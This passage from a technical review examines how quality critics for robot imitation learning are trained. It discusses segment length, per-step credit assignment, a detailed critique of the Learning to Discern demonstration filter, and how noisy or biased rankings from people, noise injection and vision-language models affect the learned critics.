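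For example, take γ = 0.9, ν = 5 and δ = 0.05. With a budget of 10,000 steps to watch, the limit is lowest at a segment length of about 34. With 100,000 steps, it is lowest at about 46, because a larger budget allows longer segments. Assmus and colleagues also found that the best length rose with the budget when they trained policies for HalfCheetah with simulated judges. They tried lengths from 5 to 40 steps and six labelling budgets, with 4,000 training runs per setting.

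Judges in both studies assessed the segments directly, so neither study gives a best length for segments that inherit their trajectory's label. Inherited labels add another reason to avoid very short segments, since most of these don't contain the flaw that determined the trajectory's rank. The best length also depends on how long the flaws last.

Even accurate scores for short segments can be misleading. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) trained policies that take the desired quality as an input. One version used a single quality label per trajectory, and another gave each step a local label, based on a score measured from eight steps before it to eight steps after. On Square, the policy succeeded 84.3% of the time with trajectory labels, 48.0% with local labels and 71.0% with both. On Transport, a harder task, it succeeded 13.3% of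 the time with trajectory labels and 3.7% with local labels.

The local score depended heavily on the stage of the task, because approaching an object looks different from inserting it. The researchers tried to correct for this by ranking each step only against others from the same tenth of the trajectory, but a policy could still raise its local score without getting closer to finishing. Randomly paired segments may create a similar problem for a critic. If it compares one demonstrator's approach with another's insertion, the difference between the stages may hide the difference in quality. Pairing segments from the same stage would reduce this problem, but it requires a way to recognise the stages.

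### Finding the steps that earned the label

Another approach is to keep the trajectory's label and work out which steps were responsible for it. In a simulator, a researcher can test this directly by deleting a step and replaying the rest. *TrajEvolve* (2026) does this with successful runs in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. A step is necessary if the task fails without it, and redundant otherwise.

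In one run, the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table. It took four steps to search two unrelated drawers, then six to find, pick up, clean and deliver the knife. All four search steps were redundant, but a label for the whole run would have marked them as successful. They weren't necessarily bad decisions, since an agent that doesn't know where the knife is has to look somewhere. The test also relies on exact replay, which isn't possible with a physical robot. It only detects steps that made no difference to success, so a clumsy grip that eventually worked would count as necessary.

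Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use an expert demonstration as a guide instead. They found that a standard critic trained on segment comparisons gave almost the same reward to every step of a segment, while the true reward was concentrated at a few important moments. They argue that the loss stops separating two segments once the critic gives the preferred one a higher total reward. The training signal actually fades gradually, but with long segments the effect is similar. Over 50 steps, an average difference of 0.1 per step adds up to a lead of 5, at which point the pair has almost no influence on training. The critic can reach this point without identifying the step that mattered.

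Their method measures the distance d from each step to the most similar state and action in the expert demonstration. It then gives the step a weight proportional to exp(−d/c), scaled so that the weights in a segment add up to 1. The constant c controls how strongly the weights favour the closest steps, and 0.7 worked best in their tests. With c = 0.7, four steps at distances of 0.2, 0.3, 1.5 and 0.4 get weights of 0.36, 0.31, 0.06 and 0.27. The segment's score is the weighted sum of its step rewards, and the rest of the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same.

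Gao and colleagues tested this on eight simulated manipulation tasks with one expert demonstration. With 100 comparisons, the trained policies succeeded 62% of the time on average, against 45% for policies trained with the same critic without weights. With 200 comparisons, the figures were 69% and 42%. The unweighted critic didn't have the demonstration, so part of the gain may come from the extra data, although cloning the demonstration alone did poorly on most tasks. With 200 human comparisons on each of two tasks, the method reached 56% and 70%, against 19% and 40% for the better of two rival methods.

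For a quality critic, though, the weights may emphasize the wrong steps. In the example, the third step is the least like the expert's and gets only 6% of the weight. If that step was the fumble that made the segment lose, training lowers its reward the least and mostly lowers the rewards of the steps that resembled the expert's. Other pairs, in which similar steps win, can correct this. The method seems well suited to finding the moments that bring success, but less suited to finding the flaws that separate one successful demonstration from another. With a single expert, it also gives little weight to steps that are equally good but done in a different style.

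*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) avoids dividing the credit. The loss depends only on a segment's total, so step values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 fit a comparison exactly as well as four values of 0.3, and other pairs usually don't fully determine the step values. This is harmless as long as the critic only ranks segments, but it causes problems when a training algorithm uses the same critic to evaluate individual steps, as most methods do.

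PAWS therefore trains and uses the critic on segments. The critic estimates each action's advantage, meaning how it compares with the alternatives. Under the regret model, the sum of these advantages over a segment is the negative of its regret. PAWS then clones the recorded actions, giving every step in a segment the same weight, exp(A/λ), where A is the segment's total advantage. With λ = 1, a segment with A = 1.2 counts 2.2 times as much as one with A = 0.4. A smaller λ concentrates training on the segments with the highest A. In the manipulation tests, Taranovic and colleagues set λ automatically so that the equivalent of about 10% of the data substantially influenced training.

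On ten simulated manipulation tasks with 500 comparisons, PAWS, which weights whole segments, succeeded 78% of the time with either of two types of network. Weighting each step by its own advantage instead lowered success to 67% and 63%. With 50 comparisons, success was 51% and 52% with segment weights and 40% and 44% with step weights. In another test, the researchers trained a critic on 64-step segments and used it to weight shorter ones. Success fell from 78.2% at 64 steps to 75.8% at 32, 69.9% at 16 and 64.3% at 8. A critic trained on segments of one length therefore seems to work best on segments of that length.

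The test data suited this approach. It came from four policies of different skill, so a segment from a good policy tended to be good throughout, and longer segments made it easier to tell which policy had produced them. Taranovic and colleagues chose this setup because they consider it closer to human operators of varying expertise than the common practice of adding random noise to individual expert actions. They expect step weights would probably do better with such noise. They also acknowledge that PAWS is less effective when a segment mixes good and bad actions, since every step gets the same weight. If a mostly clean demonstration contains a brief fumble, the good steps in the same segment also lose weight.

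## Learning to Discern: a critic trained on good, okay and bad demonstrations

Kuhar and colleagues built Learning to Discern (L2D) to choose demonstrations for behaviour cloning. It starts with one set of demonstrations that somebody has sorted into good, okay and bad, and a second set without labels. L2D trains a quality critic on segments that inherit their demonstration's label, then uses the segment scores to decide which whole demonstrations to keep. It works entirely from recordings, so it needs neither robot access nor a success signal.

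### How L2D scores a demonstration

L2D judges behaviour in segments of 48 steps, or 2.4 seconds of a Square recording, because a single observation reveals little about how well the demonstrator is working. For example, a gripper hovering above the nut may be about to close or may just have missed, and only the surrounding steps show which.

Even 2.4 seconds of a demonstration can be ambiguous. Reaching for the nut is normal at the start of an attempt, but near the end it usually means the operator has dropped it. Kuhar and colleagues therefore add the normalised time t/T to each observation, where t is the current step and T is the length of the whole demonstration. Robometer instead trains its model to predict this fraction as a progress label. Because T is unknown until the attempt ends, the Learning to Discern critic can score finished recordings but not a robot that is still working.

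Next, an encoder with a recurrent network compresses each segment into an embedding of 12 numbers. Its job is to place segments of similar quality close together, so that the critic can learn from few labels. Kuhar and colleagues train the encoder before the critic, using a triplet loss. Each training example consists of an anchor segment, a positive that should lie near it and a negative that should lie further away. If d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a fixed margin, then

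loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + m)

If the positive is 0.6 from the anchor, the negative is 0.9 away, and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.7. Training pulls the positive closer to the anchor and pushes the negative away until the negative's distance exceeds the positive's by at least 1.

The choice of triplets affects what the encoder learns. For some triplets, Kuhar and colleagues take the anchor and the positive from different demonstrations in one quality class and the negative from another class. This separates the classes, but some stages of a task look the same whoever performs them. Every Square demonstration ends with the nut on the peg, so to separate a good ending from a bad one, the encoder would have to use some irrelevant difference.

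They therefore sample other triplets by position. The anchor and the positive are opening segments or closing segments from any two demonstrations, both of the same kind, and the negative comes from a different part of the task. These segments are much shorter, with 12 steps at the start and 6 at the end. Kuhar and colleagues expect these triplets to stop the encoder from overfitting to the habits of particular demonstrators.

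The critic then learns to score these embeddings from the pairwise loss on random segments from two different classes. As in Christiano and colleagues' work, the loss allows for 10% of labels being random.

This loss doesn't set a cutoff between good and bad scores, so L2D adds a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the scores as a blend of bell curves, one per class. Kuhar and colleagues fit the curves to segment scores from the labelled demonstrations. Suppose the good segments average 1.0, the okay ones 0.2 and the bad ones −0.6, all with a standard deviation of 0.4. A new segment counts as good if it scores above 0.6, where the good and okay curves cross.

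To judge a new demonstration, L2D samples segments from it, classifies each and calculates the share classified as good. It ranks the demonstrations by this share and keeps the top ones.

Kuhar and colleagues compare the procedure to a majority vote, since it counts the good segments but ignores how good or bad each segment is. In the example, a demonstration with six segments at 0.7 and two at −2 is 75% good. It ranks far above one with eight segments at 0.5, none of which count as good, even though the first demonstration averages only 0.03 and the second averages 0.5. A brief but serious mistake therefore lowers a demonstration's rank only slightly.

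### What each part contributes

To test the parts of the method, Kuhar and colleagues had the critic score Square demonstrations from operators it had not trained on. They measured how far apart the scores for the three classes were with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the scores of one class to match the distribution of another.

| Parts included | Good to okay | Good to bad | Okay to bad | Total |
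|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ranking only | 0.130 | 0.143 | 0.147 | 0.420 |
| Plus triplets by class | 0.337 | 0.213 | 0.414 | 0.964 |
| Plus normalised time | 0.535 | 0.649 | 0.589 | 1.773 |
| Plus triplets by position | 0.604 | 0.848 | 0.417 | 1.869 |

The total rises with every addition, but it ignores the order of the classes. If good segments consistently scored above okay ones and okay ones above bad ones, the distance from good to bad would equal the sum of the other two distances. After the first addition, the good-to-bad distance is 0.213, smaller than either of the others, so the okay scores can't have fallen consistently between the good and bad ones. In the full system it is 0.848 and the other two add up to 1.021, which is much closer to the right order. The last addition therefore seems more useful than its small effect on the total suggests, even though it brought okay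 and bad closer together.

Wasserstein distances also grow with the scale of the scores, which the pairwise loss doesn't determine. Doubling all of a critic's scores would double its total without improving its rankings. The rows can be compared fairly only if the scores are on a common scale, and Kuhar and colleagues don't describe any rescaling.

Normalised time adds the most (0.809). Kuhar and colleagues attribute this to context, but normalised time also carries information about speed. It rises by 1/T at each step of a demonstration lasting T steps, so the critic can infer the demonstration's full length from any two consecutive frames. Over a 48-step segment, it rises by about 0.25 in a better demonstration of average length and by about 0.13 in a worse one. The critic could therefore separate the classes by demonstration length, even when the segment itself shows nothing wrong.

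Kuhar and colleagues also tested the triplets sampled by position more closely, using a different encoder. Without these triplets, the total distance was 0.72. Using opening segments raised it to 0.87, and stretching or compressing the segments in time, as data augmentation, raised it to 0.92. Adding closing segments brought it to 1.24.

Sampling by position requires someone to know in advance which stages don't reflect quality. The choice seems reasonable for Square, but it could go wrong in a task where a careless ending makes a demonstration bad. Cube stacking may be such a task, since Kuhar and colleagues report that policies trained on randomly selected stacking demonstrations sometimes dropped the cube from an unsafe height. If the closing segments included the release, these triplets would train the encoder to treat careful and careless releases alike.

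### Familiar demonstrators

For the main tests, Kuhar and colleagues split the 300 Square demonstrations into labelled and unlabelled halves, each with 50 demonstrations per class. In the test with familiar demonstrators, each of the six operators contributed equally to both halves. L2D picked 50 demonstrations from the unlabelled half, and the researchers then trained a policy with memory on these and the 50 good demonstrations from the labelled half.

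| Selection method | Good | Okay | Bad | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18 | 16 | 16 | 0.44 |
| ILEED | not given | not given | not given | 0.54 |
| L2D | 43 | 4 | 3 | 0.66 |
| Oracle | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

ILEED estimates each demonstrator's expertise without quality labels. The oracle is an ideal selector that knows the true classes. The table counts only the 50 newly selected demonstrations, but Kuhar and colleagues also include the 50 good ones from the labelled half, so they give L2D's result as 93 good, 4 okay and 3 bad.

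L2D matched the oracle's success rate, but not necessarily by judging quality. The labels follow the operators, and every operator appears in the labelled half, so a critic that only recognised operators could have picked 50 good demonstrations out of 50.

### Unseen demonstrators

In the harder test, the two halves come from different operators. Kuhar and colleagues again had each method pick 50 of the 150 unlabelled demonstrations, but this time they trained the policy only on those 50.

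| Selection method | Good | Okay | Bad | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18 | 16 | 16 | 0.20 |
| Triplet loss only | 23 | 20 | 7 | 0.36 |
| ELICIT | 23 | 20 | 7 | 0.38 |
| Pairwise ranking only | 27 | 20 | 3 | 0.38 |
| L2D | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |

ELICIT keeps demonstrations that match the predictions of an expert policy. The version with pairwise ranking only, adapted from T-REX, selected just three bad demonstrations, the same number as L2D. L2D did better because it distinguished good demonstrations from okay ones more accurately, selecting 8 okay ones compared with the ranking-only version's 20.

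The differences in policy success are less certain. All ten success rates in the two tests are multiples of 0.02, as they would be if each came from a single set of 50 runs. If so, L2D fell short of the oracle by one run and beat pairwise ranking by three, and both differences could easily be due to chance. It beat random selection by 12 runs, which is much less likely to be chance.

A bigger problem is that Kuhar and colleagues trained the critic on only three people and tested it on three others. Each half of this test contains 50 demonstrations per class, and no operator appears in both halves. Robomimic has only two operators per class, with 50 demonstrations each, so each half must contain all the demonstrations from one operator in each class.

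In the training half, the labels "good", "okay" and "bad" each in effect identify one person. Training on triplets sampled by class therefore pulls together segments from the same person and pushes apart segments from different people, as one would to train an encoder to recognise individuals.

The critic ranked the new operators sensibly, which suggests that it learned more than operators' habits. But with only three people to rank, much of this result could be luck. A critic that ordered them by some irrelevant habit would still put the good operator first one time in three. All 39 good demonstrations come from that one operator, so they are far weaker evidence than 39 independent successes. The six operators allow eight such splits, and results from all eight would show how much the ranking depends on which operators are in each half.

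Speed is one cue that could carry over to new people. If the lengths in each class followed a bell curve with the means and standard deviations that Mandlekar and colleagues report, the 50 shortest of the 150 demonstrations would include about 32 good, 10 okay and 8 bad ones. By this rough estimate, selecting by length finds more good demonstrations than pairwise ranking, which found 27, but fewer than L2D, which found 39. L2D therefore probably learned something beyond duration, but selecting by length would have been a useful baseline.

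Speed also affects the policy results. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, trained policies on the recordings of the two better and the two worse Square operators and noted when each run succeeded. Policies trained on 100 better demonstrations succeeded within 25 seconds in 55% of runs, against 35% for policies trained on 100 worse ones. Within 100 seconds, the success rates were 57% and 52%. Most of the 25-second gap on this task therefore arose because the policies trained on worse demonstrations took longer to succeed. Kuhar and colleagues stopped their test runs after 500 steps (25 seconds), so they would often have counted a slow but correct policy as failing.

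In this test, selecting good demonstrations also meant selecting mostly one person's, which can help regardless of quality. With 40 demonstrations, Guo and colleagues found that policies trained on one better operator succeeded more often than policies trained on both better operators together. The difference was 0.60 in log-odds, enough to raise a success rate from 40% to about 55%. In Kuhar and colleagues' test, 39 of L2D's 50 demonstrations came from one person, while random selection mixed three people almost evenly. Some of the rise from 0.20 to 0.44 may therefore come from the consistency of one person's demonstrations.

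### New recordings and real robots

Kuhar and colleagues also collected new demonstrations for Square in simulation and for two tasks on a real robot arm, Stack and Lift. Square and Stack each had 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled demonstrations, and Lift had 60 of each kind. The real-robot recordings included camera images. As in the test with familiar demonstrators, the researchers trained the policies on the selected demonstrations and the best of the labelled ones.

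| Task | Good among selected, random | Good among selected, L2D | Policy success, random | Policy success, L2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (simulated) | 37% | 95% | 10% | 32% |
| Stack (real) | 33% | 97% | 50% | 80% |
| Lift (real) | 33% | 45% | 30% | 53% |

The selection on Square and Stack was nearly perfect. Kuhar and colleagues also show the critic's scores along two stacking demonstrations, and the scores are lower where the arm jitters or waves about. This is encouraging because the labels covered only whole demonstrations and didn't mark which parts were poor. However, they don't report how often low scores matched the poor parts across the whole dataset.

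On Lift, the critic did little better than chance. If it picked 20 demonstrations, 9 would be good, compared with 6 or 7 under random selection. This may be because lifting a cube leaves little to judge. In Robomimic's simulated version of the task, better operators need 72 steps on average, so one 48-step segment covers two thirds of the attempt. Another possible reason is that Lift had fewer labels.

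Success on Lift nevertheless rose from 30% to 53%. Perhaps L2D still removed most of the bad demonstrations and kept okay ones, but Kuhar and colleagues don't break down the rest of the selection. The gain may also be partly chance. They report the number of trials only for Stack, where the 80% success rate comes from 10 trials. If the other Stack policy also had 10 trials, the two policies succeeded 8 and 5 times. Given 13 successes in 20 trials, two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 35% of the time.

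Kuhar and colleagues describe the operators as diverse but don't say how many there were, or whether the same people recorded both the labelled and the unlabelled demonstrations. The results show that the method can work with real camera images and noisy recordings, but they add little evidence that it works on demonstrations from people who weren't in the critic's training data.

### What L2D throws away

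L2D keeps or discards each demonstration as a whole. Kuhar and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too simple, because a poor demonstration can contain good parts. They also note that the line between good and poor demonstrations is often blurry, depending on the task and the demonstrator's style.

The paper's comparisons understate how much discarding demonstrations hurts performance, because every method trains its policy on the same number of them. With familiar demonstrators, the oracle reaches 66%, well below the 78.0% that Mandlekar and colleagues reached by training the same kind of policy on all 300 demonstrations, with the same 500-step limit. A researcher who already has the recordings could have skipped L2D, trained on all of them and probably done better.

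Guo and colleagues found the same tendency in smaller datasets. They added worse demonstrations to sets of 12, 16, 32 and 40 better ones, doubling each set, and success rose every time. But mixing the two kinds equally required 13% more demonstrations than one would predict from the value of each kind alone.

Whether filtering helps depends on how poor the discarded data is. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) compares results on Robomimic and on a dataset from 15 non-experts. On Robomimic's Square task, a policy working from robot and object positions succeeded 87% of the time with all the data and 85% with only the best half, chosen by an oracle. On the non-experts' Square demonstrations, the oracle's selection raised success from 44% to 73%. L2D's main tests used Robomimic, where even perfect filtering offers little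 improvement over training on all the data.

Methods that don't use quality labels are also a serious alternative on this data. With the method in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026), 76% of the demonstrations selected from three Robomimic tasks were "better" ones, compared with 30% for random selection. L2D's share with unseen operators was 78%, though the two methods chose from different pools.

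In a later study, *Towards Effective Utilization of Mixed-Quality Demonstrations in Robotic Manipulation*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared several methods, including L2D, on Robomimic's Lift, Can and Square tasks, using between 10 and 150 demonstrations. Their "L2D (Oracle)" version kept 51.59% of the data, and its policies did 12.37% worse on average than policies trained on all of it. The name suggests that this version used the true quality classes instead of a trained critic. If so, the drop in performance comes from discarding demonstrations, and a better critic wouldn't fix it.

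Their own method, S2I, splits each demonstration where the gripper opens or closes or the arm nearly stops. It compares the segments with those from three expert demonstrations and keeps the good ones as they are. In the poor segments, it finds a more direct path and changes the recorded actions to follow it. Policies trained on the resulting data did 21.16% better on average than those trained on the original data. Some of this gain may come from the repairs, so the result doesn't show how much L2D would improve by selecting segments instead of whole demonstrations.

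*Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) removes the poor parts of demonstrations without repairing them. It first finds demonstrations that agree with the majority, then splits all demonstrations into subtasks such as picking up a mug or closing a drawer. For each subtask, it learns the usual range of embeddings from the demonstrations that agree and discards the examples that fall furthest outside that range. GiB can therefore keep a well-executed grasp from a demonstration that later goes wrong, and it requires no quality labels. But it assumes that good demonstrations outnumber poor ones, and it may discard a subtask that was done well but in an unusual style. L2D's labels could help with that problem if they come from enough people to separate style from skill.

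## Where the rankings come from and how often they are wrong

L2D learned from demonstrations that people had sorted, but researchers also rank trajectories by recording date, by adding noise, or by using a vision-language model. All of these methods put some pairs in the wrong order. The harm to the critic depends on whether the errors follow a pattern it can learn.

### Random and systematic errors

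Suppose every pair contains one careful run and one careless run, and the careful run is faster in 80% of pairs. Ann tries to choose the careful run but makes random mistakes in 20% of pairs. Ben always chooses the faster run. Both choose the careful run, which is the better one, in 80% of pairs.

Nothing in the recordings predicts Ann's slips, so a critic trained on her labels minimises its loss by scoring careful runs above careless ones, with a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. As she adds labels, the slips average out. With Ben's labels, scoring runs by speed matches every label and brings the loss close to zero, while scoring them by care leaves a loss of at least 0.50. Training therefore favours speed, and the critic gets the order wrong whenever the careless run is faster. More labels from Ben reinforce this error, and testing the critic on his other labels wouldn't reveal it.

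A majority vote of five independent raters like Ann would be right 94% of the time. Five raters like Ben would agree on every pair but still be right only 80% of the time, so agreement is poor evidence of accuracy. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites about 25% as a realistic disagreement rate between human labellers. If two raters make independent errors equally often, that rate implies each is wrong about 15% of the time, but both could be wrong much more often if they share a bias.

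If random mistakes flip a share ε of the labels, a preference probability of p becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The better run still wins more often as long as ε is below 0.5, but its lead shrinks. For close pairs, measuring a preference equally well takes about 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 20%, and about 25 times as many at 40%.

A researcher who knows ε can correct the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for a method that trains language models directly on preferences, but it works for any pairwise loss:

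corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the label − ε × loss for the opposite label)/(1 − 2ε)

This equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over the random flips. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information. Although 20% of Ben's labels are wrong, the correction wouldn't help, because scoring by speed would still fit them best.

Experiments confirm that critics tolerate a good deal of random error. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a simulated judge's random choices changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, yet the trained models followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though slightly less closely. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted the ratings used to train language-model reward models. Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 0.804 with 25% of the ratings randomised, close to the result with clean ratings, and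 fell to 0.532, near chance, when all of them were randomised. Shifting the ratings systematically did little harm, probably because this mostly changed how strong the preferences looked rather than which answer won.

Real errors often depend on what the rater is looking at. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated several such patterns, with between 10% and 40% of the labels wrong. Some simulated raters made more mistakes when two trajectories looked alike, and others when the joint torques differed. Under some of these patterns, RIME, a method that detects and removes wrong labels, performed much worse than it did with uniformly random errors. In most settings, a method with no filtering did better than RIME. One reason may be that a critic that has learned the error pattern makes predictions that match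 the wrong labels, so the filter keeps them. On a simulated walking robot, however, RIME performed better with torque-related errors than with random ones.

### People comparing videos

In the T-REX experiments described earlier, the rankings came from the true scores. Brown and colleagues also tested imperfect rankings on Hopper by sorting nine runs by true performance and then swapping neighbours at random. T-REX tolerated up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order, or roughly 5 of the 36. These errors are mild because swapping neighbours mostly misorders runs of similar quality.

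For the eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare videos of the 12 runs side by side. They collected six answers per pair and used the most common one as the label. They dropped pairs with a tied vote or a "not sure" result, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs. The remaining labels matched the true order in 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. The range in the paper's main text, 63% to 88%, leaves out Enduro.

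| Game | Correct labels | Best demonstration | Policy from true ranking | Policy from workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

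With the workers' labels, the policy beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. But the share of correct labels predicted success poorly. Beam Rider had 34 correct labels and 20 wrong ones, and Enduro had 34 correct and 24 wrong. The Beam Rider policy scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration, while the Enduro policy scored almost nothing. In Pong, nearly 80% of the labels were correct, yet the policy did worse than the best demonstration. Which pairs are wrong probably matters as well as how many, though some of these differences may be due to chance because each game had three training runs.

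Brown and colleagues expect such labels to be a worst case, since the workers hadn't produced the demonstrations themselves and some may have clicked at random. Random clicking can't explain every disagreement, though. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human preferences contradicted the programmed reward in 60% and 55% of cases in two datasets of a simulated hand turning a pen, whereas pure guessing would give about 50%. People may have judged these trajectories by something the reward leaves out, in which case it isn't clear that the labels are wrong.

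### Ranking by time

Brown and colleagues also ranked runs without a judge, by assuming that each run recorded during a reinforcement learning agent's training was better than the ones before it. On Hopper, with the worst nine runs, the resulting policy covered a distance of 10.7, against 15.1 with the true ranking and 3.7 for the best run. On HalfCheetah, it covered 51.4, slightly more than the 46.9 with the true ranking. On Ant, with the larger set of runs, it covered only 1.3, against 7.3 with the true ranking.

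The assumption that later trajectories are better suits a reinforcement learning agent, whose performance tends to rise during training. But a person who records 50 demonstrations in a row may improve at first and then get tired. Anything else that changes during the session can mislead the critic. If the later videos have brighter afternoon light, brightness may predict the labels just as well as skill does.

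### Ranking by added noise

Another way to get a ranking is to make a policy worse on purpose. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which clones a policy from unranked demonstrations and then runs it at several noise levels. At noise level ε, the policy takes a random action with probability ε at each step. Runs with less noise rank higher, and runs with the same noise level aren't compared. T-REX then learns a reward and a new policy from this ranking.

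For Atari, the noise levels were 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with 20 runs at each. The resulting labels are coarse, with five ordered classes that rank 4,000 of the 4,950 pairs of runs. For simulated robots, there were 20 noise levels with five runs at each.

D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that adding noise makes the cloned policy worse. On two robots and seven Atari games, average performance did fall almost steadily as the noise increased. The final policy from the best of three training runs beat the best demonstration in eight of these nine tasks. On HalfCheetah, it scored 973, compared with 188 for the best demonstration. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5, while the best demonstration scored 14 and the cloned policy 8.6. Brown and colleagues also prove that a policy can surpass its demonstrator under certain conditions.

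This kind of ranking has a further weakness for training a quality critic, which learns to score highly whatever is more common in runs with less noise. If the demonstrator always takes a detour around the peg, the cloned policy will too, and noise will disrupt the detour. The critic could then learn to score detours highly. Random actions also look different from human mistakes, so the critic may learn to penalise jitter but not a poor grip.

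A ranking by noise level also doesn't show how much damage the noise does. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) illustrates this with three runs at increasing noise levels. Suppose their scores are r₁, r₂ and r₃, with r₁ and r₃ fixed. The comparison with the best run pushes r₂ down with strength σ(r₂ − r₁), and the comparison with the worst run pushes it up with strength σ(r₃ − r₂). These balance when r₂ is halfway between r₁ and r₃. So if the other two runs have noise levels of 0% and 100%, the middle run gets the same score whether its noise level is 1% or 50%.

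Chen and colleagues measured how performance falls in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. The relationship was usually nonlinear and differed between tasks. An S-shaped curve fitted to each task explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption.

Self-supervised reward regression first learns a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations. It adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores to get a target value for each noise level. A new reward network then learns to make each run's total reward match the target for its noise level, so training uses the size of the differences between targets as well as their order.

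On three simulated robots, the resulting policies outperformed D-REX's by 87.5% on average. For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained five reward functions and picked the one that correlated best with the true reward, which a user without the true reward couldn't do. The gain came from both the curve and a different way of generating the noisy runs. With runs from a cloned policy, as in D-REX, fitting the curve hardly helped. On Ant, it raised the correlation with the true reward from 0.62 to 0.65 with those runs, and from 0.20 to 0.97 with Chen and colleagues' own noisy runs.

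Chen and colleagues also taught a physical robot arm a topspin table tennis stroke from five mediocre demonstrations. The arm's successful strokes returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did, with 40% more topspin.

### What a retry reveals

A single demonstration can provide a ranking of its own frames. When an operator misses a nut, backs off and tries again, the retry suggests that something went wrong just before. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* uses these retries by having an annotator mark only the start of each correction. Frames within 0.2 seconds of the mark should score lower than frames from 0.4 to 2.4 seconds before or after it. A pairwise loss trains the critic on these comparisons, with more weight on frames near the mark. Away from retries, the critic learns from ordinary progress labels.

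Both frames in a pair come from the same recording, so the critic can't fit the label by recognising the demonstrator. It can't rely on elapsed time either, because the score has to fall and then rise again.

Labeling is quick, taking annotators an average of 43 seconds per trajectory. Three annotators' marks differed by 0.19 seconds. They agreed less on when the problem began (0.51 seconds) and when the recovery was complete (0.66 seconds), so the method doesn't use those moments.

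The researchers trained the critic on 30 trajectories for each of four tasks on a physical robot, then tested it on 20 others per task. In 74% of retries, it scored the one-second period before the retry higher than the retry itself. Three critics trained without retry labels did so in at most 33% of retries. Robometer did so in only 9%, despite a value-order correlation of 0.99. Training on progress labels with artificial dips around the retries gave 49%, so direct comparisons worked better than artificial progress values. When the researchers used the critic to weight the data for behaviour cloning, the policies succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 41% for plain cloning.

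The method assumes that execution gets worse before a correction and better after it. Annotators therefore excluded failed corrections, collisions and long errors such as picking up the wrong object. An error the operator never corrects also gets no mark. If the attempt still succeeds, the progress labels keep rising through the error, so the critic may learn to score it as normal progress.

### Model-generated comparisons

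Vision-language models can compare far more pairs than people can, but they have their own biases. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, used small models to judge which of two images was closer to the goal. Suppose such a model were biased towards the second image and picked it in 80% of pairs. If the better image came second half the time, the model could be right at most 70% of the time. However, Müller and Kudenko drew the pairs at random, and their critic scores each image separately, without using its position in the pair. This bias would therefore act like random error in the critic's training data.

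They also limit the damage from wrong labels by using the critic only to guide exploration. The robot earns a reward for completing the task, plus γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step, where Φ is based on the critic's score and γ is the discount factor. If Φ is zero at the end, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(start) whatever the robot does, so errors in Φ don't change the best policy and only slow learning. For the same reason, the critic can't teach the robot to prefer a smooth success to an equally fast but clumsy one.

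Other errors depend on the behaviour itself. *PRIMT* (2025) found that vision-language models were more accurate when trajectories looked clearly different, while text-only models did better when the difference lay in how the behaviour unfolded over time. Accuracy also depends on which frames the rater sees. Liang and colleagues found that Robometer's accuracy on pairs of different quality was 27.0% higher than that of GPT-5-mini given only the final frame of each trajectory. The Square demonstrations all succeed, so their final frames would show almost nothing about quality.

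A policy's successes and failures can supply comparisons without a rater judging each pair. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, ran a policy several times from the same starting conditions. They paired frames from the same time step of a successful and a failed run, and labelled the successful run's frame as better. They also paired earlier and later frames from successful runs. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to make these comparisons on eight simulated kitchen tasks, with about 21,000 training pairs per task.

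The fine-tuned model ordered 93.6% of held-out pairs correctly, against 54.7% for Gemini 3 without fine-tuning. Newer general-purpose models may do much better, as GPT-6.1 Sol's results on RoboValue suggest. When Sudhakar and colleagues left failed runs out of the training data, accuracy on pairs of successes and failures dropped by 26%.

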